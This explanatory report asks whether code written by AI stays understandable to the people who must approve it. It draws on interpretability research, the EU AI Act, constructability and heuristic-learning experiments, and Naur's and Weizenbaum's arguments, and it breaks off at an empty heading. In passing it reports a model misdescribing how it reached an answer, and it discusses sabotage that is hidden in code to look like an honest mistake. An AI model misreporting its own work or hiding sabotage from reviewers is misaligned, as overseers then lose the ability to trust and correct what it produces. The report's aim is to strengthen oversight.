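# Whether explicit components written by AI are legible to human overseers

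## What explicit components are and what it means to understand one

An explicit component is a part of a software system whose behaviour is written out in code, rules or formulas, such as a payroll formula or a routine that sorts search results. A learned component's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The best-known learned components are neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many systems combine explicit and learned components. For example, a language model might draft an answer, and a few hundred lines of ordinary code might determine whether it is sent.

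People concerned with AI safety have usually considered explicit components easy to inspect, because anyone with the training can read them, whereas the weights of a large network are billions of unlabeled numbers. They formed this view when people wrote the components. Language models now write much of the new code at the companies that build them, and automated search sometimes finds rules that outperform the standard hand-written ones. Whether people can still inspect such code depends on what they need to learn from it.

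### One thermostat, written two ways

Take a thermostat that has to keep a room near 20 degrees. As an explicit component it needs two lines:

```
if temperature < 19: heating = on
if temperature >= 21: heating = off
```

From 19 degrees up to 21 neither line applies, and the heating stays as it was. A learned component can do the same job with three numbers:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Room temperature in degrees | −0.83 |
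| Heating at present (1 if on, 0 if off) | 1.66 |
| Constant | 15.77 |

The controller multiplies each input by its weight, adds the constant, and runs the heating if the total is above zero. At 20 degrees with the heating on, the total is −16.6 + 1.66 + 15.77 = 0.83, so the heating stays on. At 20 degrees with the heating off, the total is −0.83, so the heating stays off. The two versions give the same result at every temperature.

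However, the numbers 19 and 21 appear only in the code. To get them from the weights, someone has to calculate where the total crosses zero, which is at 15.77 ÷ 0.83 = 19 degrees when the heating is off and (15.77 + 1.66) ÷ 0.83 = 21 degrees when it is on. This takes a minute with three weights, but no comparable calculation exists for a network with billions of them.

Writing a component out explicitly helps people understand it, but a large explicit component can still be harder to understand than a small learned one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of research on explaining AI systems, counts a single perceptron (a network with one unit, which is what the table above amounts to) among the models that a person can think through unaided, but excludes systems with too many rules. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that linear models,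 rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Readable, predictable, explainable

An overseer is a person responsible for judging whether a component may go into use. A component is legible if the overseer can understand it well enough, and soon enough, to make that judgement. Understanding here covers several abilities, which go together in very small programs, but in larger ones a person can have one without the others. A component is readable if a competent person can say what each line does. It is predictable if someone who has read it can say, without running it, what it will do on a new input. It is explainable if someone can say why it works and where it would fail.

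The two-line thermostat is readable. It is also predictable, since anyone told that the room is at 18 degrees can say that the heating will be on. But explaining the rule takes knowledge that a heating engineer has and that is not in the code. A single threshold at 20 would seem to hold the room closer to 20, but the rule has two because the temperature wavers, and a single threshold would keep switching the boiler on and off. The engineer also knows where the rule would fail. If the sensor hangs above the radiator, the room stays cold, and if the sensor breaks and reads zero, the heating never stops.

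Now suppose the thermostat has one more line: each time the heating switches off, raise both thresholds by 0.1 degrees if the heating ran for less time than on the previous occasion, and otherwise lower them by 0.1. Every line is still readable, but the thresholds now depend on every spell of heating since installation, so a reader who knows only that the room is at 20 degrees and the heating is off cannot predict what happens next. It is also hard to see what the extra line is for. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) found that machine-written rules for packing items into bins were human-readable yet "largely opaque even to domain experts".

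A component that people can read and predict, but not explain, can do harm. Lipton describes a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Written as a rule, this would be clear to any doctor, who could also predict the model's output for the next patient. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. To foresee this harm, someone had to know why patients with asthma died less often.

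"Readable" is close to what Lipton, writing about machine learning models, calls "decomposable", meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. "Predictable" is close to his term "simulatable", meaning that a person can step through the model's calculations in reasonable time. The obvious meaning of a weight or a line can still be wrong in context. Lipton warns of this in linear models, where the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

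### The criterion of correct and efficient prediction

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They were looking for ways to choose examples that help people understand complex data. Researchers can apply the same test to a component by showing it to people, giving them new inputs, and counting how often they predict its output correctly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports tests of this type that measured how much various kinds of explanation helped people predict the behaviour of models that work on text and tables.

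*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) still uses this criterion and states it formally. A user can predict a model if two procedures give the same answer. In the first, the user translates the input into human terms and predicts the result from a mental model. In the second, the real model produces its result and the user translates that into human terms. For example, a user might translate a thermostat's "18.4 degrees, heating off" into "chilly, and not heating yet" and predict that the heating will come on. The user has a working mental model of the thermostat as long as such predictions keep matching what it does.

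Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that the criterion leaves open whether the user may use a tool. If tools are allowed, the user can run an identical copy of the network, so every network is interpretable. If they are not, most of modern science fails the test, since no physicist can work out the results of a large simulation by hand. He grants that the criterion makes sense for image recognition, where Kim and colleagues introduced it, because the tool there is human eyesight. For other tasks, he prefers Miller's much-quoted definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Scorzato takes the causes to be the assumptions that determine a model's results, which an expert can know without following the millions of steps between them and the output.

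His objection also applies to code. Running a component on a thousand inputs is a worthwhile test, but the overseer may still not know what it will do on an input nobody thought to try. This is why the definition of predictable includes the words "without running it". The drawback is that some components will fail the definition even though they can be explained, much as a physicist can explain a simulation whose output she could never have calculated herself.

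"Efficiently" matters as much as "correctly". Given a year, a good engineer could probably explain most programs of moderate size, but a reviewer may have only a few hours before a release. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but adds that the limits of human cognition restrict how long it can be. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to reach a single decision. A decision tree can have a vast number of branches while any one case passes through only a few of them. Similarly, an investigator can find out why a program refused one loan by following one path through the code, but a reviewer approving the program for every applicant must consider all the paths. Legibility therefore depends on the reader and the time available as well as on the component, so the same file may be legible to the engineer who maintains it and illegible to an auditor who has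 one day to review it.

### Who the overseers are, and what the law asks of them

Oversight usually involves more than one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and divides the work into layers. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in performance over many patients, and a compliance officer can order the developers to retrain the model. To intervene effectively, people need enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. The conditions the paper lists also include the time available for oversight.

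For code, the overseers are mostly the engineers who review changes, the company's safety staff, outside auditors and regulators, and they don't all need the same kind of understanding. A reviewer has to judge particular lines, while a regulator may need to know only the conditions under which the product fails. For auditors, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose something like a thesis defence, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent examiners without help from an AI. In keeping with the old division between explicit parts and weights, they want contributors to show a deep understanding of the architecture, the design and how the implementation behaves, but to understand the internals of trained models only as well as the industry at large does.

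Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is the obvious example of a legal duty in this area. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that takes in AI for employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* entry, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

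- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing in the list requires anyone to read code. Of the terms defined above, the duty is closest to predictability and the part of explainability that concerns failure. How much understanding is enough remains open, and Bodkin and colleagues complain that the article specifies it poorly. The article covers high-risk AI systems while they are in use, so it does not cover a program that an AI has written for some other purpose.

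The duty also does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "AI Omnibus", entered into force and postponed the start to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside products such as machinery, toys and lifts, the obligations begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

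### How code gets approved, and how much of it AI writes

In most software teams, humans oversee code through code review. A developer, or these days an AI agent, makes a change on a separate copy of the code base and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main version, from which the company builds its product. The pull request shows the lines added and removed, usually with a short description of their purpose, and automated tests run on the result. One or more colleagues read the changed lines, ask questions, request corrections, and approve or reject the proposal. Reviewers normally look only at the change and the code around it, so they can find every line readable and still miss an effect on a distant part of the system. Review also spreads knowledge, since at least one person besides the author has studied the code. It depends on having enough review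 capacity, which is the amount of code that the available people can examine carefully in a given time.

Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, with Google's figure at 75%. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, states that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The companies produce these figures themselves, and they sell the tools that write the code. "New code" and "merged code" may not measure the same thing, and a percentage of code gives a line of routine formatting the same weight as a line that controls access to a database.

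A more recent measure is based on tasks instead. Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90% of it. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding what she approves.

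When an AI has written an explicit component, the question is whether the people responsible for it can still understand it well enough, and in time, to judge it. One view is that explicit code stays legible whoever writes it, because the text specifies its behaviour and a competent person can read it, take it apart and rebuild it. A second is that humans can no longer understand machine-written systems once they grow large enough, even if each line is clear. A third is that overseers do not need to read the component if they have good grounds to trust its producer, meaning the AI system that wrote it together with that system's tools and checks.

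## The view that explicit code stays legible whoever writes it

On this view, a line of Python means the same thing whether an engineer or a language model typed it. Supporters argue that AI can build capable systems out of parts that people can review, provided that developers insist on this from the start. They do not claim that all machine-written code is clear.

### Building an AI through pull requests

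The fullest proposal of this kind is *Constructability*, which Segerie and Gédéon of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, posted on the Alignment Forum in 2024. Where training corrects a neural network's errors by adjusting its weights, Segerie and Gédéon would make the corrections in source code:

1. Developers write a simple first version of the system in plain code, perhaps with the help of a language model.
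2. They run it, preferably in a simulation, and see where it fails.
3. A powerful coding model writes a pull request that corrects the failure or adds a feature. The developers keep this model isolated in a laboratory, because they cannot guarantee its safety.
4. Other language models review the change, automated tests check each module, and people audit the code.
5. The developers release the audited program without the model that wrote it, and the program learns nothing further once it is in use.

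Segerie and Gédéon expect this to make backdoors and power-seeking behaviour easier to spot, and to let people trace any behaviour to the pull request that introduced it. Their closest existing example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing its own functions. They write that because a person can read those functions, "you know what it can do and what it can't do". Voyager writes its functions during play, whereas Segerie and Gédéon would check the whole library before release and delete dangerous skills such as "Combat humans".

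They ask for less than a mathematical proof of safety because they think legible code should be far easier to produce than proofs about it. They call the post "armchair reasoning" and consider their argument that the approach is safe weaker than their argument that it is feasible.

### Stockfish and the size of the code

Segerie and Gédéon use the chess engine Stockfish to answer the concern that a system built one pull request at a time might become too large to follow. Stockfish was already superhuman before it adopted a neural network in 2020. By their count, its code stayed at about 14,000 lines from version 1.0 to version 10, while its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose from 2748 to 3528. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 780-point advantage should score about 99% of the available points. They add that Stockfish was "quite understandable" in those years.

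This is good evidence that a program can improve a lot without getting longer. It is weaker evidence that the program stays legible, because people wrote Stockfish and because an engine that gains 780 points in the same number of lines may have become harder to follow. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, argues that line counts do not measure this kind of complexity. Eighty lines that all affect one another may be "a time bomb", while a 500-line program with clean modules and good tests may be easy to maintain.

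Segerie and Gédéon roughly estimate how much code a system with broad knowledge would need. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At 10 lines of code per concept, that is 100 million lines, the size they give for Apple's macOS. So the code would be no larger than software that companies already maintain. But the estimate assumes learning around the clock, without sleep. A reviewer who spent one minute on each concept, eight hours a day, would need 60 years.

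The post concedes that "the code might be huge" and that auditing it would therefore require scalable oversight, methods that use AI to help people supervise work they could not check alone. It also lists as open questions whether people would understand the parts and how unmaintainable the code would become.

### The flower recogniser

Segerie and Gédéon also built a prototype, which had to decide whether a photograph belonged to one class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The class consists mostly of daisies. They divided the flower into parts and trained a small neural network to recognise each one, with further networks to combine the results:

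| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Petal | 960 | about 90% |
| Disk (the centre of the flower) | 960 | about 90% |
| Flower head, from petal and disk | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Whole image, from flower head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76% |

A single network with fewer than 1,000 parameters reached 92%. Half the test images showed the class, so guessing would have scored 50%. (A reader's comment quotes an accuracy of 79% from an earlier version of the post, but the current text gives 76%.) The six networks have 3,890 parameters in total, about four times as many as the single network that outperformed them.

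The division into parts did help with inspection. The authors could see that the disk detector was wrong on a particular image and could plan a pull request for that detector alone. They also replaced the petal detector with one they had trained separately, and accuracy did not noticeably drop.

However, every part of the prototype is learned, so it shows little about whether people can follow plain code. The prototype also showed that a part's label can be wrong. In a discussion on *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, the pair's funding page on Manifund, Gédéon explained that a combining network can adapt to a part that has "learned the wrong task", so the system may perform well even though its "petal" detector responds to something else. This happened in the prototype before they corrected it, and she concluded that overall performance could not show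 whether each part did the task it was labelled with.

### What became of the proposal

Segerie and Gédéon sought funding for one or two months of work. They planned to extend the prototype to five image classes, replace most of its small networks with plain code, and try to build a language model from parts that people could understand. Manifund lists the project as "Not funded", with $0 raised. One commenter supported the project but thought it would most likely fail. He considered systems written entirely in plain code impractical for the kinds of AI that worry safety researchers most, and saw more promise in splitting one large model into several smaller ones.

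A similar method drew more attention in 2026 under the name "heuristic learning". Weng coined the term and does not mention constructability. In Weng's work, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote and revised game-playing programs that contained no neural network. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an early program scored 387 and then kept returning the ball along a path that hit nothing. Codex added a rule that shifted the aim sideways after a long time without scoring, and the score rose to 507. Further changes raised it to 864, the maximum.

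Weng lists explainability as an advantage of the method because such programs "can often be translated into plain language". The sideways shift is a good example, since anyone who has seen the ball stuck in its loop can say what the rule is for. But he warns that a program that only accumulates patches becomes a "big ball of mud", so the agent must keep rewriting the patches in simpler form. He also cannot imagine pure Python solving ImageNet, the dataset that supplied the flower prototype's single class.

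*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints the code changes behind one agent's progress in Dorado, a game in which two players mine gold and recruit heroes. The agent's program climbed from rank 41 to rank 2 among programs that people had written for a competition. One change raised the penalty for sending a second miner to an occupied mine from 2,000 to 5,000, and the program ranked 18th at its next evaluation, up from 29th. A reviewer who knows the rules can see the reason for the change, because extra miners add nothing to a mine's output.

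It is harder to predict from the code whether a change will help. The same agent tried a team of four heroes and, separately, tried using an ability called Sacrifice unconditionally. These changes dropped the program to ranks 46 and 43, and the agent went back to its best version. Small pull requests make each change readable and often explainable, but people may still need to run the program to learn the change's effect.

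### Programs in place of weights

The wider case for explicit components predates coding agents. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argued that people should use models that are interpretable in themselves rather than rely on after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones, because such explanations cannot match the model everywhere. She thought interpretable models were often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or the number of past offences. Her argument supports explicit components, but only those whose designers have restricted their form, for example to a short list of rules.

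Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) produce explicit components by search. A language model proposes changes to a program, the system runs and scores each version, and the next round builds on the best ones. Their developers have cited interpretability as one advantage of searching for programs. Herrmann and Pallez give reason to doubt this, since they found machine-written packing rules readable but largely opaque.

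*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim about programs written by AlphaEvolve. Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors, and they describe the results as "human-readable, mechanistic descriptions" that researchers can test like any scientific hypothesis. They took two steps beyond using programs to keep the results simple. The search scored each program on Halstead effort, which estimates how long a program takes to understand from the number and variety of its operations and variables, and they then studied the simplest of the best-performing programs. They caution that even these may not correspond to the real causes of the players' behaviour.

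*ResearchEVO* (2026), which describes a rival system, makes the related criticism that AlphaEvolve produces only code, so Google's researchers have to work out by hand what a discovery means. Its authors have an interest in making this criticism, since their own system writes a paper about each algorithm it finds.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from engineering. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, had coding agents write programs that control simulated flows of liquid and gas. The programs matched or beat the best neural network in 10 of 13 tasks, and the authors call them "compact, interpretable, and directly inspectable". One program uses a row of jets to calm the waves in a falling film of liquid. Leaving out some limits and smoothing, and rounding the numbers, it does this for jet number j:

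```
shape  = mean - 0.585*slope + 0.922*curvature - 0.228*last
action = -0.348 * (shape 11 steps ago) * 0.95^j + 0.026
```

The first line summarises the wave that the sensors measure upstream of the jet. The second waits 11 steps before acting on it, because the wave takes time to reach the jet. To adapt the program from five jets to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed only a few constants, such as the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8. A reviewer could see the whole change at a glance.

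The coefficients are less clear. Garnier and colleagues warn against reading them as a physical model of the film, so an engineer can explain the delay and the attention to curvature, but not why one coefficient is 0.922. In that respect, the coefficients resemble the weights of a small learned component. The experiment's design also favoured legible results, because its rules prohibited neural networks and required the agents to remove unnecessary branches before final validation.

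### Rules about what may be written

One commenter on *Constructability* suggested restricting the code itself. He pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs. If sabotage can look like an honest mistake, he reasoned, reviewers can exclude it only by excluding all mistakes, and no tool can find every bug in every possible program. A strict standard could avoid this problem by allowing only programs that tools and people can check. He gave as a model the C coding standard of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which includes these rules:

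- Every loop must have a maximum number of repetitions that a checking tool can confirm from the text. A task may have one endless loop for receiving requests, if the programmer marks it with a comment.
- No function may call itself, either directly or through other functions.
- No task may request additional memory while running, once it has started up.

The first two rules prevent the most common ways for a routine to run forever, and the third removes a source of failures that may appear only after a program has run for days. Software can enforce such rules on millions of lines of code, whoever wrote the code.

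However, these three rules do not guarantee legibility. The thermostat that adjusts its own thresholds after every spell of heating would comply with all of them, because it needs no inner loop, no function that calls itself and no extra memory. Yet nobody can predict its next action without knowing its history. The rules also don't require anyone to know why the adjustment is 0.1 degrees.

### What belongs to code and what to its authors

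This view rests on three premises: code has a fixed meaning, people can run and edit it piece by piece, and they can require it to follow a style. Each holds partly because of the nature of code and partly because of how careful human programmers write it.

| Premise | True of code as such | Depends on the author's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning | The programming language defines what each line does | Names and comments describe what the code really does |
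| Running and editing in pieces | Anyone with the right tools can run the program, change a line and run it again | The pieces are separate enough for a change to have only local effects |
| Holding code to a style | Tools can enforce limits on loops, recursion and memory | Functions correspond to ideas that readers already have, and someone can give the reasons for them |

The properties in the middle column hold whoever writes the code, and they are a real advantage over weights because they make code readable and help people experiment with it. Prediction and explanation rely much more on the habits in the right-hand column. Human programmers have practical reasons for these habits, since they forget what they wrote, hand code over to colleagues, and get asked why a line is there.

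AI systems that write code have some reason to keep it tidy too. Thoughtworks' *AI-friendly code design* (2025), a note from a software consultancy, reports that AI coding assistants work better in well-organised code, so design that helps people also helps the assistants. But Weng's working hypothesis is that stronger models can maintain programs with more interdependent parts. If so, an agent could keep a program simple enough for its own further work long after people could no longer follow it.

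## The view that large machine-written systems escape understanding

People complained that programs had outgrown those responsible for them long before AI wrote code. Those who think large machine-written systems will escape understanding argue that even if each line is readable, a system can become too large to follow, nobody may know the ideas behind its design, and an automated search may keep a line only because it improves the score.

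### Size

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devoted chapter 9 of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs. He had already argued in an article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), that no single person or small team could understand the inner workings of large military and government systems, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam, once they came into use. Teams of programmers built these systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by then.

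Weizenbaum expected that, as a result, organisations would make decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly. They would also be unable to change those rules, because a substantial change by people who did not understand the system would probably break it. He thought some operating systems and compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for the machine) had already reached this point.

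A large program can be hard to understand even when every line is clear, because lines affect one another. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and a thousand rules form almost 500,000. In a well-organised program most pairs don't interact, but a reviewer has to know which ones do. Similarly, a decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints. This growth supports Lipton's doubts about long rule lists and deep trees.

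A short program can also perform too many steps for anyone to follow. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates Weizenbaum's argument with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move, because the move depends on the enormous number of positions it examined.

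Weizenbaum took part of his argument from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that people could perhaps understand any machine sooner or later. Wiener worried that they might not do so in time, and that their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This is the most durable form of the argument from size, because it holds even if all the code can be understood, as long as the system acts or changes faster than people can study it.

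Size alone does not put a system beyond understanding, though. Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet they regularly ran into difficulties that the first group cleared up easily.

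Both groups worked with the same code, so the difference was in what they knew about it. A system of that size can be legible to people who have spent years with it, but a coding agent can write that much code before anyone has had years to learn it.

### The missing author

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding and that the code is secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a task well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. Naur named three things that such a person can do and that the code and its documentation cannot fully supply. The thermostat from the start of the report shows what each amounts to, and who might be able to do it if an AI wrote the program with little supervision:

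| Ability | In the thermostat | If an AI wrote the program |
|---|---|---|
| Relate each part to the world, and say what the program leaves out | 19 and 21 are room temperatures; the program ignores open windows | The person who requested it knows its purpose, but perhaps not what it leaves out |
| Say why each part is as it is | Two thresholds keep the boiler from switching on and off all the time | Possibly nobody |
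| Fit a new demand into the existing design | A cooler setting at night needs only different thresholds, not a second set of rules | The AI may manage it, but the overseer may be unable to tell whether the change fits |

Naur's evidence for the last ability came from a compiler. One group had written it, and another group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the full code, extensive design notes, and personal advice. In several important cases it still proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The original programmers spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later programmers worked without their advice, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

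Naur took these cases from his own experience or from people he knew, and he did not compare them with cases where documentation was enough. But they match a common difficulty in code review, where a change can work correctly and still damage the design. Naur points out that there are usually many correct ways to make a requested change, and that only someone with the theory can see which ones fit.

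Naur also made a stronger claim, that nobody could write the theory down even in principle. The theory depends on seeing that a new situation resembles an old one, and he thought people could not reduce this to rules, any more than they could for recognizing a face or a tune. A program therefore "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it continues to run and produce useful results. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone. On the same page, he more moderately described reviving a program as "at best costly" and likely to produce a theory that does not quite match the code. He recommended throwing the code away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

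Not every reader accepts that the theory exists only in people's heads. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics had expected Naur to treat a program as the material trace of the theory, expressed in the program's structure, and was disappointed that he did not. Naur's compiler example gives this view some support, because someone could still see the original design in the code after ten years of poor additions. But that person belonged to the original group and knew what to look for.

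If even the moderate version of Naur's view is right, a program that an AI wrote largely by itself starts out in the condition he called death. No team ever had its theory, so nobody can teach that theory to new colleagues, which was his preferred way of keeping a program alive. His other remedy was to write the program afresh. An AI can do this easily, but the rewrite helps people understand the program only if they do enough of the work themselves.

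Natalie, a programmer who discusses Weizenbaum's book on her blog, makes the same point about writing in general. She argues that people come to understand a program's logic by writing it, so those who hand the task to a language model miss the step where they would have noticed what they had not thought through.

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a system contains and the code that some person understands. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) retells Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team that, by the seventh week of its project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. Nobody on the team could explain why it had made its design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one anecdote about students, and teams got into this state long before AI, but it is what Naur's account predicts when code accumulates faster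 than understanding.

Another part of Naur's account fits AI less well. He wrote that the death of a program becomes visible when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. Coding agents now often handle such requests successfully, so a program might pass Naur's test for as long as an agent maintains it, even though no person could explain it. Successful changes used to be fairly good evidence that somebody understood the program, but they may now show only that the agent can still work on it.

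### Asking the model for its reasons

An obvious reply is that the author is still available, since people can ask the AI why it wrote a line. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave Weizenbaum an early version of this reply in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He granted that people could not easily understand programs and called this "a great shortcoming". But he thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions and methods.

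A language model can answer far more questions than any program from 1976 could. It is also available at any hour and can be asked about the same function repeatedly. In these respects it is a better source of information than a programmer who has left the company.

A model asked to explain a program may know no more about its origin than the person asking. Unless the developers saved a record of the original session, a new session has to infer why a line was written from the code and its documentation. The programmers who later took over Naur's compiler without advice from the original group were in a similar position.

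A model can misdescribe even work it has just done. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That method would also have given the correct answer, but the model had not used it.

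An overseer can use the reason an AI gives for its code if that reason holds for the code, even if it doesn't describe how the code came about. Human programmers also give reasons they thought of afterwards, and colleagues accept them if they are sound.

The extra thermostat line raises both thresholds by 0.1 degrees whenever the heating has run for less time than it did previously. A model might explain that short runs wear out the boiler, and that a warmer room loses more heat, so the next run will last longer. An engineer can check this without knowing anything about the model. If it is 10 degrees outside and 20 degrees inside, another 0.1 degrees increases the heat loss by about 1%, which is too little to notice beside an ordinary change in the weather. The explanation is physically correct, but the effect is too small to justify the line.

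So asking for reasons helps if someone can test the answers. Checking the thermostat took one line of arithmetic and some knowledge of heating. A large system has thousands of such lines, and the model can explain them all much faster than people can check the explanations.

### Search without reasons

In the cases discussed so far, the code was written the way it was for a reason, but the overseer doesn't know it. There may be no such reason when a program comes from a search that keeps whatever scores best.

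Suppose a developer has a computer test a thousand values for the thermostat's adjustment on last winter's temperatures, and 0.1 gives the lowest heating bill by a few pence. The records will list the bill for each value, but they won't show whether 0.1 did best because of the building, the boiler or one mild week in February. With another winter's data, 0.07 might have given the lowest bill. In that case, the only true explanation for choosing 0.1 would be that it happened to score best in the test.

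People also work like this. In his article, Weizenbaum describes researchers on language-understanding programs as working in "performance mode", where what counts is that the system performs. He compares them to people building a machine that rides a bicycle by shifting its weight to the left whenever it feels a displacement to the left. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, another chapter of his book, Weizenbaum (1976) complains about programmers who fix the visible trouble from each failure without any general theory of the system.

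He contrasted programs such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, with patchworks of techniques that someone had strung together until they worked. Unless there was a programming error, a user who thought one of Mathlab's results was wrong had to be disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory, which people could look up and argue about. The patchwork programs had no underlying theory to dispute.

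Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve differ from blind trial and error because a language model proposes each change and can give a reason for it. But these systems keep or discard a change based on its score, whether or not the reason is correct. A change meant to fix one problem may score well because it helps with another, in which case the comment beside it will be wrong. Removing the changed line and rerunning the program would show how much the line contributes, but not why.

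Search can still produce code that people can explain. When Codex added the sideways shift to its Breakout program, the reason for proposing the change was very probably also the reason it worked. The argument that code found by search escapes understanding is weakest where each change responds to a failure that people can see, and strongest for finely tuned numbers and for combinations of rules that nobody would have thought of, such as the packing rules that Herrmann and Pallez found opaque.

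### MYCIN and the reasons behind its rules

Holding AI to a standard that human programmers never met would be unfair. Two well-documented expert systems from the 1970s and 1980s show how legible large sets of human-written rules were in practice. Expert systems are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules.

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it was using. Buchanan, who helped lead the project, recommended this feature in his review.

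William Clancey discovered the limits of these explanations when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Anyone can read this rule and predict what it will do, but it doesn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing teeth and bones and can permanently discolour the teeth. A student who knows only the rule cannot tell whether it should still apply when a child's life is in danger and no other drug is available.

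Another of Clancey's examples is a rule about meningitis in alcoholics, which checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. MYCIN's developers put the age condition first largely so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguishes the age condition from the medical conditions around it, so a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about bacteria.

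MYCIN was therefore readable, and its individual rules were predictable, but much of the program could not be explained from the rules alone. People had written every rule, and the program could answer questions about its reasoning, but its answers could contain only what those people had put into the rules.

A language model would do better here, because it could draw the reason for the tetracycline rule from the medical literature. But when a search finds a rule that no specialist knew, the model has no such literature to draw on, and overseers would need explanations most for rules of this kind.

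### XCON and the cost of change

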